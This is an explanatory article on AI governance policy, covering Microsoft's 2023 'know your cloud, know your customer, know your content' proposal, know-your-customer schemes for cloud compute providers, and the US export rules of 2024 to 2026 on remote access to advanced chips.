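# Microsoft's KY3C principle: know your cloud, know your customer, know your content

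## What Microsoft proposed in 2023

KY3C ("know your cloud, know your customer, know your content") is a proposed principle for regulating artificial intelligence. Microsoft introduced it on 25 May 2023 in a white paper, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, with a foreword by the company's president, Brad Smith. Under KY3C, developers of the most powerful AI models would have to run them in data centres that a regulator has approved. Companies that give access to such models would, in some cases, have to identify their customers. Video, audio and similar content made or altered by AI would carry a label to inform the public.

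The name adapts "know your customer" (KYC), a duty of banks. A bank must verify a client's identity, assess the client's risk, and monitor the client's transactions for signs of crime. Each step depends on the one before. A transfer of half a million dollars means little by itself, but it looks odd if the bank knows that the account belongs to a small bakery. In *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, his written testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 12 September, Smith (2023) said the rules aim to keep banks from unwittingly serving money launderers and financiers of terrorism. He called the rules critical to US national and economic security, though he gave no figures for how much crime they stop. He also pointed to a precedent in his own industry, where large cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet, already hunt for hostile users, disable their accounts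 and screen new accounts for fraud.

### The layers and the licences

KY3C was part of a larger scheme in which Microsoft divided AI into layers and proposed different laws for each. The bottom layer is data centres with specialised chips, where developers train and run models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. The top layer is applications, such as ChatGPT, through which people use a model. An application often connects to its model through a programming interface (API), so the company that runs the application need not own the model or a data centre.

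Microsoft wanted little new law for AI applications. A bank may not refuse a mortgage because of the applicant's race, even if software makes the decision. Existing agencies would enforce existing rules and hire people who understand AI. Google had recommended much the same in a white paper a week earlier, which Microsoft quoted with approval. The two companies disagreed about the layers below applications. Fortune (2023) reported that Google wanted existing regulators to update their own rules and report any gaps they found. Microsoft wanted a new agency with the power to license models and data centres. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked Congress for licensing the week before, and Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and hosted its models, endorsed the call.

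The licences would cover only what Microsoft called "highly capable" models, the few at the frontier of the field. To get one, a developer might have to notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous abilities, let internal and outside experts test it before release, and keep monitoring it afterwards. How to define "highly capable" was an open problem. Microsoft suggested starting with a threshold of compute, the computing power used to train a model, because a regulator can measure it. It conceded that this measure was imperfect and would probably not last, since better algorithms can produce the same ability with less compute. It wanted to move "in short order" to a threshold based on what a model can do.

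Microsoft included data centres in the scheme as a means of enforcement. A regulator cannot easily see who is training a model, but training a frontier model in 2023 required a rare kind of data centre. Microsoft's Iowa data centre, built for OpenAI, held more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in training. Microsoft therefore called such sites an effective control point and proposed licensing their operators as well. It made the comparison with banks in this part of the proposal.

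### The three duties

"Know your cloud" would require the developer of a highly capable model to use only licensed data centres. The developer could rent from any licensed provider or build its own data centre, provided it met the same conditions. To obtain a licence, an operator would have to satisfy the regulator on cybersecurity, physical security and what Microsoft called "safety architecture", and possibly on compliance with export controls.

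Once licensed, the operator would also have to protect the models on its machines from theft and attack, exchange intelligence about threats with the developer and the regulator, and help enforce export controls. Where an AI system controls something like a power grid, the operator would need to be able to step in if the application's own safeguards failed. As "one possible approach", Microsoft also suggested that operators tell a regulator about any use of compute that looks like a large training run, so that the regulator could investigate. Without a rule like this, the licence for models would depend on developers coming forward voluntarily.

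The second duty, "know your customer", is the closest to banking. A company would have to know who is using a highly capable model, but only in certain instances. The only one Microsoft named was "sensitive uses", a term it did not define. Someone asking a chatbot for a recipe would presumably not be checked. Smith told the Senate that the duty was meant to reduce the risk that providers unwittingly let bad actors use powerful models for theft, fraud or other misuse.

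"Know your content" is a duty towards the public. The law would require a label or other mark on AI-generated content, such as video or audio files, and on certain kinds of original material that someone has altered with AI. Microsoft said the rule should apply "in important scenarios", which again it did not list. It promised to begin with two of its own image tools, Bing Image Creator and Designer, by attaching signed data to each file that records where it came from. It would use the technical standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft had co-founded.

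Only the second of these duties is KYC in the banking sense, with a seller checking a buyer. Under the first, a developer is the buyer and has to make sure that the data centre supplying it holds a licence. Under the third, a company discloses a fact about a file to people who may have no dealings with the company, and nobody is checked. Any success banks have had with KYC is therefore evidence, at most, for the second duty. The case for licensed data centres has to rest on other comparisons, and Microsoft offered one, the licensing of telecommunications networks.

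### Who has to check the customer?

Microsoft said its ideas needed more work, and the largest gap was in the "know your customer" duty. In the foreword to the Blueprint, Smith gave the customer check to whichever company deals directly with the customer, whether that is the model's developer, the application provider or the cloud operator. In its main text, the Blueprint assigns the check to the cloud operator and adds that more thought is needed on who should collect and keep customer data in different situations. In testimony that September, Smith proposed that cloud operators know the customers using a model in high-risk or sensitive cases. He said developers and the operators of highly sensitive applications might also need to know their customers, depending on the scenario. Later in the testimony, he listed a customer check among the conditions of a data-centre licence, without mentioning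 sensitive uses.

The choice matters because these companies have different information about the customer. The firm that sells a subscription has the customer's name, payment card and perhaps a history of their requests, while the cloud operator may see only a stream of requests from that firm's servers. A bank seldom has this difficulty, since it holds the client's account itself. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) later examined whether a regulator could approve frontier models as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and listed the spread of activities across many companies among the reasons this approach fits AI poorly.

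The texts also leave some smaller points unclear. In the foreword, the developer must know the cloud on which its models are "developed and deployed", while in the Senate testimony the duty covers only deployment. The wider reading is probably the intended one, because otherwise a developer could train a model in an unlicensed data centre and move it to a licensed one for release. In Microsoft's chart of the layers, the data-centre licence covers both development and deployment. The Blueprint does not specify who must attach labels. In his testimony, Smith gives that duty to the deployers of AI systems and asks for labels "at least" where there is a significant risk of harm.

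To see how the parts would fit together, suppose that a start-up rents a data centre to train a highly capable video model. Before the run, it notifies the regulator and confirms that the data centre has a licence. The operator sees thousands of chips working on one job for weeks and reports this. The regulator finds that the report matches the notification and takes no action. If the start-up had not notified the regulator, there would be no notification to match the report, and the regulator could investigate.

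The start-up then passes its tests, gets its own licence and sells an advertising agency access to the model through an application that runs in the same data centre. If the agency makes films about shampoo, probably no one has to check who it is. If it wants realistic footage of a politician, someone may have to decide whether that is a sensitive use and, if so, who must check the agency's identity. The foreword assigns this check to the start-up, which has the agency as its client, but the body of the Blueprint assigns it to the data-centre operator, which has never dealt with the agency.

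Finally, the agency publishes its video. The start-up has attached a label because it runs the application, so viewers can learn that AI made the footage, but not who ordered it. If the agency had built its own application on the start-up's API, the labelling duty might well have passed to the agency, which had the most reason to leave the label off.

### A hearing in the Senate

In his September 2023 testimony, Smith tried to get these ideas into a bill. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had released a framework for AI legislation, which Smith called "a strong and positive step". He said it would create an independent oversight body to license AI, with requirements that depended on the risk of the model and its use. The body would also audit companies and monitor the technology. Developers would have to test their models before release, and they and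 the companies that deploy AI would be accountable for harm. The framework also addressed deepfakes, election interference and the protection of children.

The senators' plan already included licensing. Smith offered KY3C as a way to advance several of the plan's goals. He was cautious, calling the framework "worth considering" and saying that customer checks "might be appropriate". He was firmer about the cloud, where he said that developers should have an obligation.

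### The first objections

Critics in the summer of 2023 focused on the licences that "know your cloud" depends on and paid little attention to customer checks or labels. Some were responding to Altman or the general idea of licensing rather than Microsoft's text, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to it.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most direct case against licensing on 10 June in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious developers will not apply for a licence, so a regulator has to find them, and the proposed method is to have data centres report heavy users. That works only while training is expensive, and the cost was falling fast. Between 2012 and 2019 the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 44. At that rate, a training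 run that costs $100 million would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. Their other example was Falcon, then one of the best open language models, which took 384 chips and 60 days to train. At the rental prices they quoted, that comes to between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, and they put the real figure below $1 million because large buyers pay less. They granted that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but said it would work for "a few years" at most, after which too many people could afford such a model for anyone to police them.

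Microsoft itself wrote that a compute threshold would not last, and proposed one based on capability instead. That helps to decide which models should get a licence, but it doesn't help to find the unlicensed ones. A data-centre operator can measure how much compute a customer uses but cannot readily tell how capable the resulting model will be. The Blueprint does not resolve whether the regulator should keep the reporting threshold fixed and let capable models fall below it as training gets cheaper, or keep lowering it and monitor ever more customers. The scheme could still give the regulator some early warning, since whoever first reaches a new level of capability will probably do so at great expense in a large data centre. Whether a few years of warning justifies a licensing system depends on how dangerous one expects the models to be, and Microsoft and its critics disagreed about that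 from the start.

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, objected to the monitoring itself. His 2023 study for the institute was finished before Microsoft published, and it mainly criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance as a defence against catastrophic technologies. Thierer argued that compute is much harder to control than uranium because it has endless legitimate uses and people can do AI research on consumer hardware. Governments were also spending heavily to get more of it, so he expected them to ignore calls to restrict it. He thought monitoring would frighten honest researchers, who might worry about their trade secrets, while rogue states and criminals carried on. He later told TIME that stopping unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" surveillance, and he doubted that China would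 follow the same rules. In his own summary of a Brookings debate, he warned that policymakers were drifting towards a "war on computation" and risked trading a hypothetical danger from AI for the real danger of authoritarian control over computing.

Much of this criticism overstates what the Blueprint proposed. Microsoft did not propose inspecting home computers or capping anyone's total compute, and a rule for a few very large data centres is much narrower than Bostrom's global monitoring. But the objection gets stronger over time, for the reason Kapoor and Narayanan gave. As training gets cheaper, a regulator that wants to keep up has to monitor smaller and smaller sites. The point about China also stands. Microsoft agreed that national rules alone would not be enough and that moving a trained model across a border was "trivial". It proposed cooperation among countries with shared goals,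 which leaves out the countries Thierer had in mind.

Critics also complained that licences protect the companies that already have them. Neil Chilson and Thierer, writing for the Federalist Society on 5 June, argued that any regulator of a single industry tends to end up serving it, and that established firms which help to write the first rules can impose costs on their rivals. Kapoor and Narayanan called the lobbying for licences a case of regulatory capture. They also made a security argument, that if thousands of applications rely on one company's model, a single flaw exposes them all. Their worry about concentration is in some tension with their claim that licences can't be enforced, since an unenforceable licence should not concentrate the market much. The two claims can both be true only if honest developers obey and dishonest ones don't. Universities and small firms would then bear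 the cost of a rule that does little for public safety.

Microsoft has an interest in licensing. It rents out the kind of data centre that developers would be obliged to use, and in the Blueprint it offered to help governments define both the threshold and the conditions of the licence. The Blueprint had already given two answers to this charge before the critics made it. The class of models is narrow, so most developers would never need a licence, and those who did could choose among several vendors or build their own data centres. The first answer is persuasive. The R Street Institute, warning a US agency about the burden of regulation on small firms, cited the European Commission's estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act would cost roughly $193,000 to $330,000 at the outset and $71,400 a year after that. Such sums could ruin a small company, but they are minor beside the cost of training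 a frontier model. The second answer is weaker. Microsoft wrote that licensing "would ensure" a choice of vendors, but a licence only permits a company to compete, and the number that do will depend on how many can afford the chips and meet the security conditions.

A Brookings commentary that named both Altman and Smith found licensing insufficient by itself, especially if it covered only models above a certain scale. Chilson and Thierer asked what expertise a new agency would have that existing ones lack, given that the risks of AI in policing have little in common with its risks in music. This objection applies less to the Blueprint than to a licence for all AI, because Microsoft proposed leaving applications to the agencies that already regulate them and giving the new body only models and data centres, where the same expertise applies across uses.

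Open models, whose developers let anyone download and run them, are the hardest case for KY3C. Once a model is on the internet, its developer cannot know which cloud it runs on, so a strict duty to use licensed data centres would amount to a ban on releasing any highly capable model in this way. There would also be no provider to check the customer, and a user who runs the model alone can leave out the label. Smith told the senators that the effect of licensing on open-source models was among the "critical consequences" to consider, but he suggested no solution. He also said that customer checks and labels would have to be balanced against privacy and freedom of expression, and he thought that a focus on the riskiest uses, with adequate safeguards, could strike that balance. In late October 2023 Microsoft still supported a coordinated global licensing regime for frontier models, according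 to the entry *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

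## Customer checks for rented computing power, 2023 to 2024

Microsoft had left open which company should check the customer. In October 2023, Janet Egan of the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the companies renting out the chips should do it. They cited Microsoft's proposal as a precedent, but they wanted to identify who is building a model, whereas Microsoft's "know your customer" duty was about who uses a finished one.

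Egan and Heim started from a gap in US export controls. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and no law required an American cloud provider to check who was renting them. Egan and Heim thought rentals were easier to control than sales. Nobody can recall a chip after export, and a buyer can combine many small shipments into a large cluster, whereas a cloud provider knows how much each customer uses and can cut them off at any time. They therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, which a bill in Congress had proposed that July. They argued that a ban would cost American companies business and push China to build its own capacity or rent elsewhere.

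They also argued, apart from any concern about China, that customer checks would help governments identify frontier developers. Few organisations can afford the compute to train a frontier model (they cited an estimate of $50 million for GPT-4), and most developers rent it because building a data centre is impractical. A list of the biggest renters is therefore nearly a list of frontier developers. A government with that list would know whom to question about safety and could check whether companies were keeping their voluntary promises.

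### How the scheme would work

A provider would first need to know which customers to check. Egan and Heim proposed deciding this by counting the total operations a customer's rented chips perform. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can calculate this figure by multiplying the hours by the chip's speed. Checks would apply above a limit, initially set at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2. In 2023 only a handful of models reached that level. The government would review the limit regularly, lowering it if better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous and raising it if society learned to manage the risks.

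A customer's total grows over time, so the provider would set alerts, for example at 50% and 80% of the limit, and finish its checks before the customer reached it. A customer who reached the limit unchecked would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few customers to reach it unexpectedly, because an order of this size costs tens of millions of dollars and usually goes through a sales team. They also thought nearly all customers would fall either far below the limit or well above it.

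For customers above the limit, the provider would collect roughly what a bank collects from a company:

- the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, directors and board members
- the name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number of key staff and of every "beneficial owner", meaning anyone who controls the company or holds at least 25% of it
- a general account of what the compute is for, and details of anyone to whom the customer sublets it.

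The provider would check these answers against government registries and continue to monitor the customer's usage. If a customer said it was running a finished model but its usage looked like training, the provider would review the customer again.

The government would write a "high-risk" profile, and the provider would report to it only the large customers that fit, so most would never be reported. A customer could fit the profile by being on a US sanctions or export blacklist, having strong links to a country of concern, having unclear funding, or requesting far more compute than the leading models need.

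Whether a provider could refuse a customer would depend mostly on other laws. Egan and Heim recommended changing export rules so that companies on the Entity List, the US export blacklist, could not rent compute above the limit without a licence. They also wanted the government to be able to order a provider to pause or stop service to a customer that broke the scheme's rules. If the safety promises of AI companies ever became law, the provider could ask for confirmation that a customer was following them before letting it train a model, and the customer check would begin to serve the same purpose as Microsoft's licence for models.

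Egan and Heim acknowledged several gaps in the scheme. It would miss some specialised models that need little compute but raise concerns about chemical weapons or hacking, and it would not cover running finished models. A customer could hide its identity behind a shell company or spread its work over several providers, and American antitrust law might restrict providers from sharing information with each other. Companies that train in their own data centres have no provider to check them, so the government would probably need new authority to include them. This last gap is large because several frontier developers own their data centres.

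### What a cloud provider can see

The scheme assumes that a provider can recognise a large training run without reading the customer's files. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption the following March, using companies' privacy policies, published research and six interviews with providers. They found that providers already hold names, payment details and the internet addresses customers log in from, though customers can fake much of this. Billing data is far harder to fake, and it shows which chips a customer rented, how many and for how long. Providers also measure power use and the traffic between machines to keep their data centres running, and some record how hard each chip is working.

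Cloud services are designed so that providers normally cannot inspect a customer's code or data. A provider may be able to tell that tens of thousands of chips have been training something for two months, but not whether the model is a chatbot or a protein-design tool, or whether the developer ran a safety test. Newer chips have a sealed area in which a customer could prove one such fact to the provider without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues considered this promising, but nobody had yet fully validated it in commercial use.

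Telling training from other work is also harder in practice than in the laboratory. In one set of experiments, software identified with 95% accuracy which of ten types of AI model a job was using. Heim and colleagues pointed out that researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They suggested asking customers to declare what they are doing, then using the software to check the declaration. Customers can disguise their work, though doing so would probably slow it down.

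The provider can more easily establish the total amount of compute. It multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, how long they ran and the share of that speed they achieved. This total is an upper limit on the size of any single training run, since the customer may have run several smaller jobs. The limit is enough to rule out most customers without further investigation.

### From executive order to draft rule

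The US government had been moving towards customer checks for a different reason. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, using them briefly and moving on before investigators could trace them. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 to address this. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the basic rental of processing, storage and networks, to verify their foreign customers.

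President Biden extended the customer checks to AI on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. The order gave the department 90 days to propose rules requiring IaaS providers to report any foreign customer who trains a large model that could help with cyberattacks (Federal Register, 2023). Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to identify their customers and report in the same way. Until the department wrote its own technical definition, a model would count if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster in a single data centre with fast connections between machines and a peak capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second.

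The second condition left a gap, because a customer willing to wait three months could have exceeded the first limit without meeting the second. Heim and colleagues estimated that a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, if the chips achieved 34% of their top speed. Finishing in that time takes a cluster with a peak of only about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, well under the order's figure. The department had the power to close this gap in its own definition.

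The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, published the draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on 29 January. The draft set no compute figure and left the definition of a large model to later notices.

Each American provider would have needed a written customer identification program. It would have had to establish whether each new customer was American, but the remaining duties applied only to foreign customers. Before opening an account for one, the provider would collect the name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number of the customer and its beneficial owners, and log the internet addresses they used. It would then verify their identities, with documents or by other means, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who they were. The program would also have to set out what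 the provider would do if verification failed, including when it would refuse or close an account. Providers would keep the records for two years after an account closed and certify their programs to the department every year.

Foreign resellers would have to run the same checks. If a reseller failed to do so and did not fix the problem, the American provider would have 30 days to end the relationship. The bureau also proposed a power to restrict or ban accounts for a foreign person, or for people in a whole country, if there was evidence of repeated use for cyberattacks.

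Providers would have to file training reports within 15 days of a deal that could result in a large model, or of learning about such a deal. "Knowledge" would include awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid reporting by ignoring the signs. The report would name the customer and give the expected number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the measures protecting the finished model from theft. A provider with a good anti-abuse programme could be exempted from the identity checks, but not from these reports. Wilful violations could bring fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

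The draft covered far more customers than Egan and Heim's scheme, but it checked American developers less. A student in Lisbon who took a free trial of an American server to host a website would have had to prove who she was, though nobody would have checked her under Egan and Heim's scheme. An American start-up training the world's largest model would have had to show only that it was American, instead of going through Egan and Heim's checks. Executive Order 14110 did require such a start-up to report its own training, but the government would have depended on the developer's word. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to check domestic developers too. The government would have learned of a foreign customer's training run but had no clear power to halt it. Heim and colleagues noted that no existing authority required a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might do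 harm later.

California came close to requiring checks on domestic customers. Senate Bill 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer renting enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut down that customer's resources. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

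### The dispute over the draft

The draft drew 522 comments. The US Chamber of Commerce and several trade associations argued that it would cost a great deal and achieve little. The bureau estimated the cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The low figure is based on 25 affected companies and the high one on 1,837, almost all of them telecoms resellers that may not rent out computing. The bureau did not estimate the benefits in dollars.

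Some of the 21 commenters had already warned in 2021, when the department first asked for views before the draft, that skilled hackers would get around any identity check. That seems right for the cases Trump's order was written for, because a hacker needs a cheap server for a few days and can use a stolen card or a forged passport, or rent from a company in another country. The objection is weaker for training reports, because a customer who wants 60,000 chips for three months would find it harder to stay anonymous.

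Commenters also warned that customers would leave for foreign clouds. Egan and Heim had the same worry about their own scheme and wanted other countries to adopt matching rules. Customers who need only ordinary servers can rent them all over the world, but a frontier developer had few places to go in 2024. Egan and Heim cited an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres with enough power for a large training run, most of them held by American technology companies, and only a minority had the right chips. A rule that drove customers away would still give foreign companies a reason to build more such data centres.

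The Software & Information Industry Association and the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and human rights groups, raised concerns about privacy and legal process. A training report would have given the government a customer's payment details and login records without a warrant or subpoena. This would have been a modest intrusion for a large company, but the broader identity checks would also have created files on many private individuals abroad.

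The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, argued for starting with identity checks alone. One practical reason for that order is that companies know how to verify a name but are still learning to recognise a training run. However, identity checks affect more people than any other part of the draft and are the easiest part for a hacker to evade. If the concern is AI, Egan and Heim's approach of thorough checks on a few very large customers looks like the better first step, though it would hardly help against hacking.

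Microsoft filed its own comment on 29 April 2024. Friedman (2024), in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, reported that the company wanted the department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and minimize the customer data collected. This request is compatible with KY3C, which Microsoft had proposed a year earlier. KY3C reserved its checks for sensitive uses, while the draft rule would require American cloud providers to check every foreign customer, most of whom have nothing to do with AI.

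Microsoft's proposal was still in some tension with Smith's defense of customer checks, which pointed to banks as the example. Banks check every customer, partly because they can't tell in advance which ones pose a risk. Microsoft relied on the banks' reputation for vigilance while asking for a much lighter duty. It also had money at stake, as one of the largest companies that would have had to comply.

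### What banks' experience suggests

Customer checks are expensive for banks. Egan and Heim cited an industry estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States, and $274.1 billion worldwide, on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. Even the bureau's highest estimate of the cloud rule's cost is less than half a percent of the U.S. figure.

The benefits of this spending are much less clear. Ronald Pol, a researcher on money laundering, estimated in 2020 that the rules deprive criminals of less than 0.1% of their proceeds, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. These figures are rough, since nobody knows how much money criminals make, and they leave out any crime the rules deter. Still, they make it hard to cite banking as proof that customer checks work. The comparison with compute is also imperfect, because a cloud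 scheme would be meant to show the government who is training large models, which it could do without seizing anything.

Egan and Heim drew mainly warnings from the history of banking. The Bank Secrecy Act required American banks to report large cash transactions, but for more than a decade regulators did not enforce it and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Egan and Heim concluded that a cloud regulator must be willing to impose serious fines from early on.

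Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers split their money into smaller amounts, a practice known as structuring, which Congress later made a crime. A developer could similarly try to split a training run between compute providers. This is harder than splitting a deposit because the chips work best in one place with fast connections between them, but a developer could train for a month with one provider, then move the half-finished model to another and continue. Heim and colleagues therefore wanted providers to measure how fast a customer uses compute as well as how much, since a customer who moves every month still needs a very large cluster each time.

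Banks also have international help that had no equivalent for compute in 2023. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, sets common standards and names countries that fail to meet them, and 166 national units exchange intelligence on suspicious money. But a cloud provider looking for frontier developers has a short list of very large customers and can investigate each one properly, whereas a bank has to find a few criminals among millions of clients. This is the best reason to think checks on compute could do better than checks on money, and it applies only if the rule stays narrow.

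The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* marks the order as defunct. The revocation ended the instruction to collect training reports and to make foreign resellers check their customers. It did not affect Trump's 2021 order, so the draft rule kept its original mandate only for the identity check on every foreign customer, however small.

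## Export rules and hard cases, 2025 to 2026

After January 2025 the US government still wanted to know who was using American chips, but for a different reason. Microsoft had proposed customer checks to keep providers from unwittingly helping people misuse powerful models. The officials who wrote the export rules of 2025 and 2026 wanted to keep computing power away from Chinese companies, and they cared much less about what a given company planned to do with it.

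Five days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, on terms that varied by tier of country, and controlled exports of the weights of certain closed models (the numbers a model learns in training). Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In guidance on due diligence the same month, the bureau warned exporters that they might need a licence to supply a foreign cloud provider if they knew that the provider would train models for Chinese companies and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

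The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily. That is closer to Microsoft's original concern, though a provider that doesn't look for misuse would have none to report. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues had gone much further. They proposed a "pause button" for AI, under which governments would track chips and their users to block dangerous training runs. Egan and Heim had wanted customer checks for a more limited purpose, which was to let a government find and question frontier developers. A pause would need the cooperation of every country with enough chips, including China, and export controls aimed at China probably make that cooperation harder to get.

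### The remote access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia.

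The bureau narrowed this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November. The rule controls the supply of chips to data centres rather than treating rentals as exports. Anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them, or transfers them within a foreign country now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives certain companies a "significant" volume of compute. These companies have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Supplying a data centre in another country, such as Thailand or Norway, also requires a licence if it serves such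 a customer, although Johnson described the affected data centres as being inside the restricted countries.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of a chip's computing power, summed over all the chips involved. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the limit also applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so an operator can't stay under it by spreading the work over several such sites. In describing what counts toward the limit, Wiley refers to compute provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to compute provided to "companies". The difference matters to an operator with twenty small Chinese customers that might exceed the limit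 together but not individually.

The duty continues after the chips arrive. Suppose a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai. The owner or operator needs a licence at that point, even if it bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter.

Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The main threat is therefore to their supply of new chips, which is serious because they have to keep replacing their hardware. Morrison Foerster called some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable.

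The bureau will review licence applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or posts for a social network, on the ground that they do not pose the same threat to national security.

A separate part of the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be passed on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, as Stan (2026) noted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The bureau also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and said it would consider penalties, including import restrictions, for countries that tolerate evasion.

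The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. The 2024 draft on customer identification went out for comment first, as is usual, and never became law. This time the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export-control statute to skip that step. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau attributed the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written.

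John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". American policy was less consistent, because in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security had begun to consider, case by case, applications to sell China chips of up to 21,000 TPP, such as Nvidia's H200. With a licence, a Chinese company could therefore buy an H200 for use in Shanghai or rent one from a cloud provider in Malaysia. The rule treats rentals more like sales, and its strictness will depend on how many licences the government grants.

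### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit therefore equals roughly 760 H100s.

Dividing 12,000,000 by 16 gives the chips' combined speed on 16-bit numbers, 750,000 trillion (7.5 × 10¹⁷) operations per second. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% of top speed, the cluster would perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and take about 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or ten and a half years, to reach the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's 2023 order. With 8-bit numbers the chips run twice as fast, but training would still take more than five years.

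A customer who stays just below the limit of 760 chips can still train a capable model, though not one at the 2026 frontier in any useful time. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with the same peak speed. A cluster at the limit could do that in about five months.

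The bureau's limit also differs from the one Egan and Heim proposed because it applies to computing capacity rather than total operations. A customer with a small cluster would eventually reach a limit on total operations. Under the bureau's limit, a customer can run 500 H100s for a decade without crossing it, while one with 1,000 crosses it on the first day. Capacity is easier for an operator to work out, since the operator needs only a chip count and a specification sheet. The bureau's limit also applies to running finished models as well as training them, which Egan and Heim had left out. It therefore covers a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s abroad to answer customers' questions, even if the company never trains a model.

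### What a data centre must know

The rule requires data centres to perform "robust due diligence", including on whether persons in the listed countries directly or indirectly own their customers. This goes further than a general identity check, which establishes that a customer is who it claims to be. The operator must find out who owns and controls the customer, whom the customer is working for, and how much compute these companies use across the operator's linked sites.

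Suppose a Singaporean company wants to rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia. Its registration is genuine, its directors have valid passports, and it pays on time, so it would pass an ordinary identity check. But the data centre's chips need a licence if a company in Shenzhen owns the Singaporean company through a holding company in the Cayman Islands. They also need one if the Singaporean company has no Chinese owners but sublets the chips to a firm in Shenzhen, because the rule covers indirect access. US officials suspected a real Singaporean company, Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips. Johnson reported that Megaspeed and Nvidia had made deals worth $12 billion, and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

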